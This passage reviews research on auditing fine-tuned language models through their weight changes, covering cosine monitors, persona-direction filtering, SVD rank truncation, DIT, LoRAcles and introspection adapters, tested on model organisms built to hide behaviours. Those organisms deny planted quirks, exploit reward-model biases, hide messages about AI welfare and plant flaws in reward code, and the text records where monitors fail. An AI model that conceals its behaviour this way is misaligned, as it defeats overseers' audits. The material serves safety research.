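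If this gradient were a good direction for misalignment, the weight changes of misaligned models should point along it. Nadaf computed the cosine between the gradient and the weight changes of three public models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For comparison, Nadaf also used the first training step on various datasets. With the common optimizer Adam, that step is the sign of each entry of the training gradient.

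| Weight change | Cosine with $\nabla\mathcal{M}$ |
|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.000003 |
| Finished model, bad medical advice | 0.0028 |
| Finished model, extreme sports advice | 0.0033 |
| Finished model, risky financial advice | 0.0037 |
| First step, insecure code for education | 0.0179 |
| First step, secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step, insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step, benign chat | 0.0235 |
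| First step, insecure code with answers shuffled among prompts | 0.0317 |

Among the weight changes made by training on real text, those of the three misaligned models scored lowest. The first training step on harmless chat scored six to eight times higher. This cosine would be worse than useless as a monitor, because it would rank harmless chat as more dangerous than the misaligned models.

All of these cosines are statistically distinguishable from zero. With about ten billion trained weights, two random directions have a cosine of around 0.00001, so even 0.003 is hundreds of times larger than expected by chance. Nearly any training on text seems to push the weights slightly along $\nabla\mathcal{M}$, for reasons Nadaf could not establish.

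A small difference related to intent appears when everything else is held fixed. Nadaf grouped the questions into 75 clusters and compared insecure code with its educational counterpart on the same questions. The first step on insecure code had the higher reading in 69% of the clusters. The difference in cosine was about 0.0014, which was statistically clear but only about 7% of the level that both datasets shared.

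The first-step reading did, however, predict which clusters of questions would shift most. Nadaf trained the model on each dataset and measured how much the margin moved for each cluster. The first-step reading correlated with this movement at 0.77 to 0.80, and the relationship was already present after 20 steps and hardly changed up to step 375. The correlation compares questions with each other, not datasets, so it is not an early warning of misalignment. Some questions shift more easily than others, whatever the training data. The prediction worked almost as well for the educational control, and the reading from one dataset predicted the movement caused by the other nearly as well as it predicted the movement caused by its own.

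The trained models' answers also did not differ between the two datasets as expected from GPT-4o, where Betley and colleagues had seen more misaligned answers after training on insecure code. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of the insecure-code models' answers as misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational models. These rates fit Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code rarely has a reliable effect on models of this size. Because none of these models was strongly misaligned, Nadaf's first-step experiment provides little evidence about how a strongly misaligned model's weights differ from those of its educational counterpart.

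### Why both cosines can be right

Fierro and Roger found that the weight changes of misaligned models point towards $w$, and Nadaf found that they are nearly perpendicular to $\nabla\mathcal{M}$. These results are compatible because the contrastive vector $w$ is the difference between the final weights of two training runs, while the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{M}$ is the slope at the initial weights. The gradient does not capture how that slope changes during training.

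An invented model with two weights shows how far apart the two can be. Let the margin be

$$\mathcal{M}(x, y) = x + y^2$$

and let training start at $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Moving along $y$ seems to have no effect at first, but further out it has a large one. Now compare three fine-tunes:

- A bad one ends at $(0.1, 10)$, with a margin of 100.1.
- Another bad one ends at $(0.2, 9)$, with a margin of 81.2.
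- A harmless one ends at $(1, 0)$, with a margin of 1.

The two bad fine-tunes have cosines of 0.01 and 0.02 with the gradient, while the harmless one has a cosine of 1, so a monitor based on the gradient would get all three wrong. But the two bad fine-tunes have a cosine of more than 0.99 with each other, so a monitor based on either of them would detect the other.

Real models need not curve like this. Even without curvature, a long movement with a small cosine can raise the margin substantially, because the change in the margin is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the movement and the gradient. Nadaf did not measure what happens between the first step and the end of training, but found that finished models match each other much more closely than they match the gradient. The shifts in activations had a shared-direction score of 0.90 for the three misaligned models, compared with 0.11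 for random adapters.

The forecast is compatible with the small cosines for a different reason. Multiplying every reading by the same small number does not change a correlation across questions. So the first-step reading can rank the questions well even if only a tiny part of the final weight change lies along the gradient.

A monitor's reference direction should therefore come from finished fine-tunes. As a shortcut, a reader of Fierro and Roger's post suggested treating one of the model's own outputs as a training example, computing its gradient, and comparing that with a weight difference. One concern raised in the discussion was that a gradient from a single example may be too noisy. Nadaf's results raise a second concern. Averaging over many examples removes noise, but the averaged gradient is still the slope of the loss at only one setting of the weights.

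Comparing each checkpoint only with its neighbours does not seem to help either. Rao and colleagues measured how sharply the path of a LoRA adapter turned during training, because earlier work had linked a sudden turn with the onset of misalignment. They found a turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour, and later phases had many turns whether the model was getting better or worse. This measure has no fixed reference direction, so it can show that training changed direction but not which way.

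### Blocking the direction during training

Nadaf also tested whether a persona direction causes emergent misalignment, and the experiment shows a second difference between activations and weights. Nadaf had the original model read the same answers twice, once with a prompt that described the author as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the author as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only the prompt's description of the author. At each of three middle layers, Nadaf kept up to four directions of this difference, which together form the persona subspace.

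During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed the part of the activations that lay in this subspace,

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the persona directions at that layer. After training, Nadaf took the filter off and tested the model normally. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7% of answers misaligned. With the filter in place during training, the figure was 0.0%, and with a filter for a random subspace of the same size it was 27.5%.

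The filtered model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, and its rate of bad answers in the training domain fell from 90% to zero. So the filter may have blocked the ability to play any bad character, not misalignment in particular. The random subspace is also an imperfect control, because it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace did. Still, it is hard to doubt that the persona subspace matters, because adding its main direction to the untouched model made as many as 45.4% of answers misaligned, while a random direction of the same size had no effect.

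Nadaf then applied the same idea to the weights, in separate runs that trained only the two matrices through which each layer writes its output. Nadaf removed the persona directions from every gradient, so that no update could write directly into them. This barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it.

The likely explanation is that a layer can affect the persona directions without writing into them. Its output passes through many later layers, which can convert a change in some other direction into a change along the persona directions. Filtering the gradient blocks only direct writes, so training can still produce this indirect change, whereas filtering the activations at three layers removes any change along the persona directions that reaches those layers.

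Direct writing does work if someone forces it. Perin and colleagues turned a persona vector into a weight change without any training, by adding a term to a layer's output matrix that always writes along the vector. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ and right singular vectors $v_i$, the term is proportional to

$$\bar{s}\,\Big(\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(\mu^{\top} v_i)\, \sigma_i v_i\Big)^{\top}$$

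where $\bar{s}$ is the persona vector scaled to length one and $\mu$ is the layer's average input. The signs ensure that a typical input pushes the output towards the trait and not away from it. This raised the evil score to 63.3 in Llama and 62.0 in Qwen. Likewise, when Nadaf allowed training to write only into the persona directions, 11.5% of answers still became misaligned. Writing along the persona vector is thus one way to make a model misaligned, but ordinary fine-tuning does not depend on it.

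This makes it risky to build a weight monitor from a persona vector by measuring how much of $\Delta W$ writes along it. In Nadaf's finished models, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. A better reference comes from the weight changes of models that are already misaligned, as in one of Fierro and Roger's two versions of $w$. Nadaf took the main output directions shared by the three finished models and prevented a new fine-tune from using them. The margin fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The effect is modest and its statistical support borderline ($p$ between 0.03 and 0.05), and the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Still, the shared directions seem to carry some of the change, whereas those taken from activations did not.

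### Using the score

Fierro and Roger doubt that a developer could do much with their monitor's output, a single and possibly unreliable number for how evil a model has become. A high cosine doesn't show what the model would do, in which situations, or which training examples were responsible. The monitor is probably best used to decide which checkpoints deserve a proper behavioural test. Even that would require knowing the normal range of cosines for harmless fine-tunes of the same base model with the same training method. Schreiber and Goldstein add that the evidence so far comes only from models with about 7 billion weights, far below the size at which they found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code.

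They also question what $w$ represents. The evil answers behind it are recognisable as evil to a person or a judge model, so the direction may capture only recognisable misalignment. If a model behaved well while pursuing an unwanted aim, its weights might have changed quite differently. Fierro and Roger hope that the direction generalises. One advantage they note over activation monitors is that a weight change is visible before the bad behaviour has ever been triggered. However, they expect the method to miss bad behaviour that arises from the model's reasoning during use instead of from a disposition learned in training.

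Nghiem and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much a monitor depends on being calibrated with the right kind of example. When they left all three harmful-advice datasets out of the calibration, their seven-trait monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints from those datasets, but the calibration still included models misaligned by extreme sports advice. When they removed that dataset as well, the monitor missed 68%.

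## Keeping only the largest part of the change in models trained to hide a behaviour

Unlike classifiers and contrastive vectors, SVD rank truncation, a method from 2026, doesn't need examples of the bad behaviour to compare a new model with. An auditor keeps only the largest part of the difference between the new model's weights and the base model's, adds that part to the base model, and asks the resulting model about its own habits. The method's developers designed it for models that have learned to deny a behaviour. They hope the denial takes up a smaller part of the weight change than the behaviour does, so that truncation removes only the denial.

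### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it believes it is producing training data.

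Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways:

- For the document-trained models, they fine-tuned on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The documents describe the behaviour without demonstrating it.
- For the transcript-trained models, they fine-tuned on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant behaves this way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

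Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them to deny it. An automated questioner extracted confessions, and another language model rewrote the answers without the confessions. Half of the models were then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with KTO, which also pushes the model away from answers marked as bad, here the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

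The first LoRA adapter stayed frozen while a second one learned the denials, and Sheshadri and colleagues then added the two together:

$$\Delta W = \Delta W_{\text{behaviour}} + \Delta W_{\text{hiding}}$$

The labels are slightly inaccurate. The second adapter's training data included 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour, to stop the model from losing it, so $\Delta W_{\text{hiding}}$ probably contains some of the behaviour too.

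The comparison of auditing tools uses an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that chats with the suspect model and can use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent must make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if a judge model finds the true behaviour among them. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes the openings of many different texts, and the suspect model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format.

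All 56 Llama models show their behaviour more often than the original Llama does. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but some of these hardly show their behaviour, so an audit can't be expected to find it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of the Qwen models on prompts meant to trigger the behaviour. Only seven showed it both more than half the time and clearly more often than the original Qwen.

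### One component per matrix

*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, the post that introduced rank truncation, describes this procedure:

1. Take the SVD of each matrix's weight difference and keep only the largest component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$. Set the rest to zero.
2. Add these rank-1 changes to the base model.
3. Put 15 prompts to the new model that invite it to confess. One of them asks it to imagine a private confession box for language models and to name a quirk it would normally avoid mentioning.
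4. Give the 15 answers to an investigator (GPT-5), which makes ten guesses. Score them as in AuditBench.

One example used the model that favours Anthropic researchers. With its full adapter, it answered the confession-box prompt blandly, saying that it sometimes hedged too much. With the rank-1 version, it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by presenting different personas. It did not name Anthropic, but an investigator could work out the affiliation from there.

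The idea came from looking at the adapters. In the adapter that the post plots, most matrices have a stable rank between 1 and 2. The largest component's share of the squared Frobenius norm is one divided by the stable rank, so this component makes up at least half of the change in these matrices. The developers guessed that it holds the behaviour and the smaller components hold the training to hide it. They call the guess speculative and say there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to store two behaviours in separate components.

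A small example shows what would have to be true. Let the behaviour be a change that responds to one input, and let the hiding respond to another:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum has singular values 4 and 3, and cutting it to rank 1 gives back exactly the behaviour. But suppose the hiding responds to the same input as the behaviour:

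$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This sum has only one nonzero singular value, 5, so it is already rank 1. Truncation removes nothing, and the model's denials continue. If the 3 in the first example were a 5, truncation would keep the hiding and delete the behaviour.

The method works cleanly only if the change that produces the behaviour is larger than the change that hides it, and the two changes use perpendicular inputs and perpendicular outputs. The training loss does not make learned behaviours perpendicular, although singular vectors are perpendicular by construction. Overlap seems quite likely, because a question about the model's habits is relevant to both the behaviour and its hiding. The method also truncates each matrix separately, so the behaviour would have to be the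 largest component in most of the matrices that matter.

The example also shows that a low stable rank is weaker support for the hypothesis than it looks. The matrix that does not separate at all has a stable rank of 1, lower than the 1.56 of the matrix that separates perfectly.

AuditBench trained the two adapters one after the other, so anyone with both could test the hypothesis directly by checking whether the largest component of their sum comes mainly from the behaviour adapter. The post does not do this and describes the hypothesis as unverified. Keeping only the largest component may also work because denial under questioning is fragile and any damage to the weight change breaks it. Shrinking the whole of $\Delta W$ to the size of that component would test this explanation.

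### Strong results on half of the models

Over nine repetitions, the investigator identified the behaviour in an average of 85% to 98% of document-trained models but only 18% to 38% of transcript-trained ones. If the ends of these ranges are the results for the four kinds of training, the overall average is about 60%.

This result roughly matches the best tool in AuditBench. On document-trained models, the text-continuation tool reached 86.6% when the models were trained to hide the behaviour by imitation and 82.6% when they were trained to hide it with KTO. The tool doesn't need access to the base model or any weights. On transcript-trained models, truncation did no better than plain conversation, which finds the behaviour about a third of the time when the hiding was trained by imitation.

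The comparison isn't quite fair to either side. GPT-5 is a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which favours truncation, but Haiku could follow up on a suspicious answer, while GPT-5 saw only 15 fixed answers. The post plots an adapter for Qwen 3 14B, whereas AuditBench's main figures are for Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to retrain their KTO models after finding that a data error had trained them to invent user messages, so the two sets of results may not be for the same models.

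Running the same investigator with the same 15 prompts on the untruncated models would show how much the truncation contributes. The post gives examples of answers from those models but no success rate. It also has no results for harmless fine-tunes, so its success rates measure how well the method names a behaviour that is present, but not how often it would wrongly report one. An investigator with ten guesses could also get some right by naming common chatbot faults, since the list of behaviours includes flattery and deferring to users.

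*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later paper on the method, reports the same split between the two kinds of model. It adds a second method, adversarial decoding, which compares the scores that the fine-tuned model and a reference model give to each possible next token and exaggerates the differences. Adversarial decoding did as well as truncation without inspecting the weights, and it also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model. Results at this level therefore don't require access to the weight difference, although *LoRAcles*, covered in the next section, reads adapter weights and reports the best results on AuditBench.

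### Why transcript-trained models were harder

One of the developers' two explanations for the split is that transcript-trained models are less able to describe their own behaviour. Truncation can at best undo the hiding, which returns a model to the confession rate it had before it was trained to deny the behaviour. According to the post, that rate was 59% for document-trained models and only 10.5% for transcript-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark gives similar rates of about 51% and 9%, falling to about 2% and 1% after KTO.

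A rate of 10.5% does not look low enough to explain the failures by itself. If each of the 15 prompts had an independent 10.5% chance of drawing a confession, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.105)^{15} \approx 0.81$$

which is far above 18% to 38%. But the average hides large differences between models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that most transcript-trained models did not confess reliably even before the hiding training, and that some did so mainly when the questioner forced the first words of the reply. If a few models produce most of the confessions, 15 ordinary prompts will get nothing from the others, however well the truncation works. This makes the explanation plausible again.

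The other explanation is geometric. Stable ranks in the transcript-trained adapters were less concentrated near 1, which might mean that the behaviour and the hiding are spread over several components and cannot be separated. The difference in stable rank is real, but the two-by-two example shows that we cannot tell from stable rank whether the two are separable.

The amount of training may matter more. Both kinds of model went through their data once, in batches of eight and at the same learning rate, so the document-trained models took 5,000 steps on 40,000 documents and the transcript-trained models took 750 steps on 6,000 transcripts. More steps usually produce a larger weight change, so learning the behaviour may have changed the weights more than learning to hide it in the document-trained models, but not in the transcript-trained ones. Nobody has tested this, but training on fewer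 documents would be an easy test.

Measuring how often the truncated transcript-trained models confess would help to choose between self-knowledge and geometry as explanations. If the rate returned to about 10%, truncation would have removed the hiding, and the limit would be what the model can say about itself. If it stayed near 1%, the hiding would have remained after truncation.

The results for individual behaviours are consistent with the method depending on what the model says or shows in a short conversation. The investigator easily found deference to users and seeking an emotional bond. It did badly on behaviours that appear only in particular situations, such as hiding messages in training data or planting flaws in the reward functions that the model writes for other AI systems. None of the 15 prompts creates such a situation, so the investigator has to rely on the model confessing.

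### Fifty-two biases at once

The developers also tried the method on a model with many hidden habits. It is a replica of one that Anthropic trained for a blind auditing game, in which three of four teams found out what was wrong with the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built the replica on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released it with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

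The model exploits supposed biases in reward models, the automatic graders that score answers during reinforcement learning. Its training included documents describing 52 of these biases. One supposed bias is that reward models give higher scores to answers that write numbers with a decimal place, even where it is silly, as in "August has 31.0 days". The model learned to exploit the biases in general, including some that its later training never rewarded, and to conceal that it does so.

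The investigator again had ten guesses, so it could name at most ten of the 52 biases.

| Components kept per matrix | Biases identified | Investigator mentions reward models | Mentions of "reward model" in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | no | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 3 |

The stable ranks of this adapter were much higher than those in AuditBench, so the developers expected a single component to hold too little of the change. The results agree with that, but the experiment was brief and the numbers are very small. There is no result for the full adapter, so it is unclear whether the investigator would have found fewer than three biases without truncation.

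Other methods reveal more about models like this. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary web text and counted which tokens fine-tuning most often made more likely. On models with planted biases, one pass produced tokens related to about a third of the biases. This figure is not directly comparable with three out of 52, because finding a token related to a bias is easier than naming the bias.

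Kocher and colleagues also tried to separate several changes in one model. They took a model fine-tuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code, and grouped the boosted tokens that rose in the same contexts. One group was about baking, another was mostly about code (with a stray "Cake"), and a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which reflected the headings in the training documents. This works because different texts bring out different changes. An SVD of the weight change doesn't use any texts, so it can only split the change into perpendicular pieces ordered by size.

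### Ordinary fine-tuning has no single largest part

One would expect an adapter trained narrowly on one behaviour to have a dominant component. Sheshadri and colleagues list this narrowness as a limitation of AuditBench, since a disposition that emerges more diffusely may be harder to find. The weight change in Altaf's instruction-tuned model had an average stable rank of about 10% of the maximum. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, that would be a stable rank of about 100, with the largest component holding about 1% of the squared norm. Cutting such a change to rank 1 would discard nearly all of it, and the remaining component might well concern formatting, as many of the largest directions in ordinary chat models do.

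An auditor could keep more components, as in the follow-up, and the developers suggest using the stable rank to decide how many. But each extra component may also bring back some of the hiding, and an auditor who does not know what the model is hiding has no obvious way to tell when to stop adding components.

The document-trained models' confessions may partly be recall, because those models were trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour. Ordinary training rarely includes such descriptions. In this respect, a model that became more flattering because users rewarded flattery is closer to the transcript-trained models, on which truncation did no better than conversation.

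## Training models to describe a weight change in words

Rank truncation relies on a model's existing ability to report its own habits, and the models trained on transcripts could report very little. Several groups have tried to train that ability instead. They fine-tune hundreds or thousands of models, each on something they chose, and then train one more model or adapter to describe in words what each one learned. This gives an auditor a sentence, which is more useful than a cosine similarity if it is accurate.

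### An adapter that makes a model describe its own fine-tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, define the task as answering questions about a weight difference. The input is a base model $M$, a fine-tuned version $M'$ and a question $q$ about how they differ, and the output is an answer in ordinary language. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), has four steps:

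1. Choose a question, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and a label $y_i$, such as "Harry Potter".
2. Have another language model answer everyday questions as a fan of that topic, and fine-tune a copy of $M$ on the answers. This gives a model $M_i$ whose correct description is $y_i$.
3. Repeat this for thousands of labels.
4. Train a single LoRA adapter $A$ that, when added to any of these models, makes it answer the question with its own label.

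The last step minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \ln P_{M_i + A}\big(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,<t}\big)$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the correct description and $M_i + A$ is the fine-tuned model with the adapter's weights added. The loss is small when every fine-tuned model, with the same adapter added, gives its own description a high probability. Only $A$ changes during this training. Afterwards an auditor adds $A$ to a new fine-tune of $M$ and asks the question.

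Weights can be added in any order, so $(M + \Delta W) + A = (M + A) + \Delta W$, where $M$ is the original model, $\Delta W$ is the weight change and $A$ is the adapter. $M + A$ can therefore count as an interpreter whose input is $\Delta W$. But this input is added to the interpreter's own weights, so the auditor still has to run the suspect model. Goel and colleagues note that the adapter could also interfere with the change it is supposed to describe.

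Goel and colleagues made their main test hard for anyone who only chats with the model. Each of 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes had a hidden topic, such as Pac-Man or the Harlem Renaissance, and included it in its answers only if the message began with a code containing three secret digits. When the code was wrong or missing, the training penalised any departure from the base model's answers. They trained the DIT adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in its training data. A judge model scored each guess from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical).

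| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its topic | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Guess from its answers to 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| The same 20 questions, with the secret code | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| DIT, without the code | 4.76 | 4.82 |

Without the code, DIT did about as well as another language model that could read 20 answers given with the code. An agent built on GPT-5.1 did badly on the Qwen models even after 100 queries to the original and fine-tuned versions.

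The method needs hundreds of training models but not many thousands. On Qwen3-4B, the score rose from 1.60 with 18 models to 3.24 with 72, 4.17 with 291 and 4.73 with 1,165, but hardly improved with more. Training each one took 29 seconds on one GPU and cost less than two cents, so the whole set of 4,660 cost about $75, not counting the cost of the training text.

### Where DIT transfers and where it fails

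The adapter still worked on triggers that were not in its training data. When the trigger was an invisible zero-width space instead of a code, the score was 4.66 with the space at the start of the message and 4.58 with it at a random position. LoRA ranks up to 64 also made no clear difference.

For full fine-tunes, the score was 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B, where 43% of the guesses got the lowest mark and 31% the highest. The fully fine-tuned Qwen models also showed their topics less readily. When Goel and colleagues asked for the topic and supplied the correct code, these models scored 1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 models. The lower score on Qwen3-4B may therefore be partly due to weaker behaviour rather than a failure to describe it.

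In a separate test, each of 8,860 models was fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about a single headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline, which never appeared as a sentence in the stories. DIT scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned model for a news story and having another model summarise it scored 3.65 and 4.11, so DIT's advantage is much smaller when the fine-tuned behaviour is easy to observe.

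The judge in this test was lenient about factual errors. It gave full marks to a summary that added a crowd of 10,000 to a dragon boat race. It gave three out of five to a summary in which officials delayed road repairs, when in the real headline they had taken money from libraries to pay for the repairs. A high score means the adapter found the right subject, but the details may be wrong.

Neither adapter worked well on the other's kind of model. The topic adapter scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. Asking the model directly scores between 1.0 and 1.2. This is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for a change in values, who doesn't know beforehand whether the model learned a topic, a set of facts or a disposition. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of variety in their training models.

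DIT also failed to find the secret digits. An adapter trained to report them got 0 out of 100 right on each of five base models, which is what random guessing would give. Goel and colleagues speculate that naming a hidden topic only requires setting off some version of the behaviour, whereas naming the trigger may require running a detector backwards, like recovering a password from its scrambled form. Khilar's ranking of tokens did recover pieces of triggers from the weights of small models, so the weights contain information about the trigger for at least some backdoors.

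Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found another reason for poor transfer. The DIT adapter memorises its training models. In their runs the loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, and performance on AuditBench, the set of models trained to hide a behaviour, then declined slightly. Their remedy is to make extra training models by averaging the weights of two existing ones,

$$\tilde{\theta} = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_j$$

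and to train the adapter to give a combined description. This costs no further fine-tuning, and it raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. It also helped on models whose trainers had used a different rank, learning rate or number of epochs, although the tasks in that test had all appeared among the training descriptions. The adapter only had to recognise a known task in an unfamiliar model.

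### Feeding the weight change in as tokens

*LoRAcles* takes a different route to variety and also changes the input. A LoRAcle is a copy of the base model with an adapter of its own, and it receives the weight change as part of its prompt. The auditor never runs the fine-tuned model, so a fine-tune that has learned to deny its behaviour gets no chance to answer. The release notes for a version built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, titled *LoRAcle*, give the procedure:

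1. In each of the 48 layers, take the weight differences of seven kinds of matrix: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention block, and three from the MLP block.
2. Keep the top 16 singular directions of each. For matrices that read from the model's running vector, these are the right singular vectors. For the two kinds that write back into it, they are the left ones. Either way, each direction has the same length as the running vector.
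3. Put $16 \times 48 \times 7 = 5{,}376$ placeholder tokens in the prompt, grouped by the rank of the direction they stand for.
4. At the output of an early layer, add one direction to the activation $h$ at each placeholder, scaled to the activation's own length: $h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\hat{v}$.
5. Let the later layers process the result together with the auditor's question.

This format omits some information that matters for values. Each direction $\hat{v}$ has length one, so a LoRAcle receives the order of the singular values but not their size, and has little information about how severe a change is. It also receives the singular vectors from only one side of each matrix. The refusal and flattery matrices in the two-by-two example at the start share their left singular vectors, so they would produce identical tokens if they were changes to a matrix that writes to the running vector.

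The tokens also omit the sign of the weight change. The code finds the directions from $\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W$ or $\Delta W \Delta W^{\top}$, and neither product changes if $\Delta W$ becomes $-\Delta W$. Adding Ilharco and colleagues' toxicity vector to a model would therefore give the same tokens as subtracting it. Fine-tuning on opposite traits rarely produces exactly opposite weight changes, so other differences may reveal which is which. But a tool for finding which way a model's values shifted should not depend on those differences.

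Training a LoRAcle requires many adapters with correct descriptions. To produce these with little work, *LoRAcles* trains each small adapter on a few ordinary web documents, then trains the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents. The paper calls this self-supervised because nobody has to invent a behaviour for each adapter. Its published dataset has about 27,600 training adapters, each trained on one to 22 documents on subjects such as managing asthma or towing a trailer. Some questions are only about the topic, and others are about a detail, such as the marine life in a particular underwater cave. The largest training runs used up to 100,000 adapters.

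LoRAcles trained this way can describe some behaviours from the weights of a full fine-tune. They can also detect subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. For example, a model told to love cats can pass on that preference through lists of random numbers. Nobody could find the preference by reading the lists, so this is one of the clearest cases where looking at the weight change has an advantage over looking at the data.

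### How well LoRAcles do

*LoRAcles* reports the best results on AuditBench. In *blessed_run_2*, the developer ceselder (2026) reports results for a version built on Qwen3-14B, based on six answers per model. At least one of the six answers named the hidden behaviour for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of all answers named it. These scores are probably a little high, because ceselder chose this checkpoint partly for its results on the test sets. Five training cycles later, the model's score on a test of finding triggers had dropped from 60% to 35%.

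In a breakdown that averages 55%, the figures are 71% and 50% for models trained on documents, depending on how they learned to hide the behaviour, and 57% and 43% for models trained on transcripts. The gap between document-trained and transcript-trained models was far wider for rank truncation. One would expect a narrower gap from a method that doesn't require the suspect model to have information about itself.

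Some of the Qwen3-14B models in AuditBench hardly show the behaviour they were trained to have, so a LoRAcle may report what the training was about even if the model does not act on it. Such a report would help someone reconstruct the training data, but it would be a false alarm for someone judging the model's values.

Unlike DIT, the LoRAcle could name some triggers. It named the trigger in 30% of its answers, and at least once for 12 of 20 backdoors. These triggers were situations a sentence can describe, such as a request to correct spelling, rather than random digits.

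ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, varied how many singular directions per matrix another version received. It found the behaviour in 8.9% of AuditBench models with one direction, 28.6% with eight and 42.9% with 48, though only 32.1% with 64. For this LoRAcle at least, the largest direction alone carried little of the usable information, which makes it less likely that the behaviour sits in the largest component and its concealment in the rest. The same notes warn that grading against a loose paraphrase of the true behaviour makes scores 1.3 to 2.5 times as high.

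Improving the training adapters has helped more than adding more of them. According to *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench from 4.8% to 9.8%, but raised the average over four test sets only from 12.4% to 13.6%. ceselder, in *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, got a much larger gain by changing how the adapters learned. These adapters imitated 11,000 personas, such as a person with a given job or interest. The AuditBench score rose from 52.3% to 72.8% when ceselder trained each adapter on the probabilities that a model playing the persona gave to its 20 most likely next tokens, as well as on the text that model produced. Such an adapter presumably learns more of the persona, which gives the LoRAcle more to detect.

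In the result most relevant to learned values, this LoRAcle failed to detect emergent misalignment in a model trained on financial data. Every other LoRAcle that ceselder had tried with the same family of recipes had also missed it. A likely reason, which *LoRAcles* lists among the method's limits, is that these models currently bring out only the most salient change. In a model trained on bad financial advice, that change is probably the financial advice, and the broader misalignment is a side effect. The other main limit is hallucination. The Qwen3-Coder version usually gets the subject of a fine-tune right but sometimes attaches the wrong name to an event.

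### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, kept the design of DIT and varied the behaviours. They fine-tuned 682 models in eight categories, most of them from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours are close to dispositions, such as downplaying fire risks or encouraging unhealthy dependence, and others are harmless quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter to make all these models describe themselves, then used a round of DPO to train it to prefer accurate descriptions over wrong ones.

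With this adapter as its extra tool, the investigator agent in AuditBench succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues had measured 58% for the best tool in their own experiments. When asked directly, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time.

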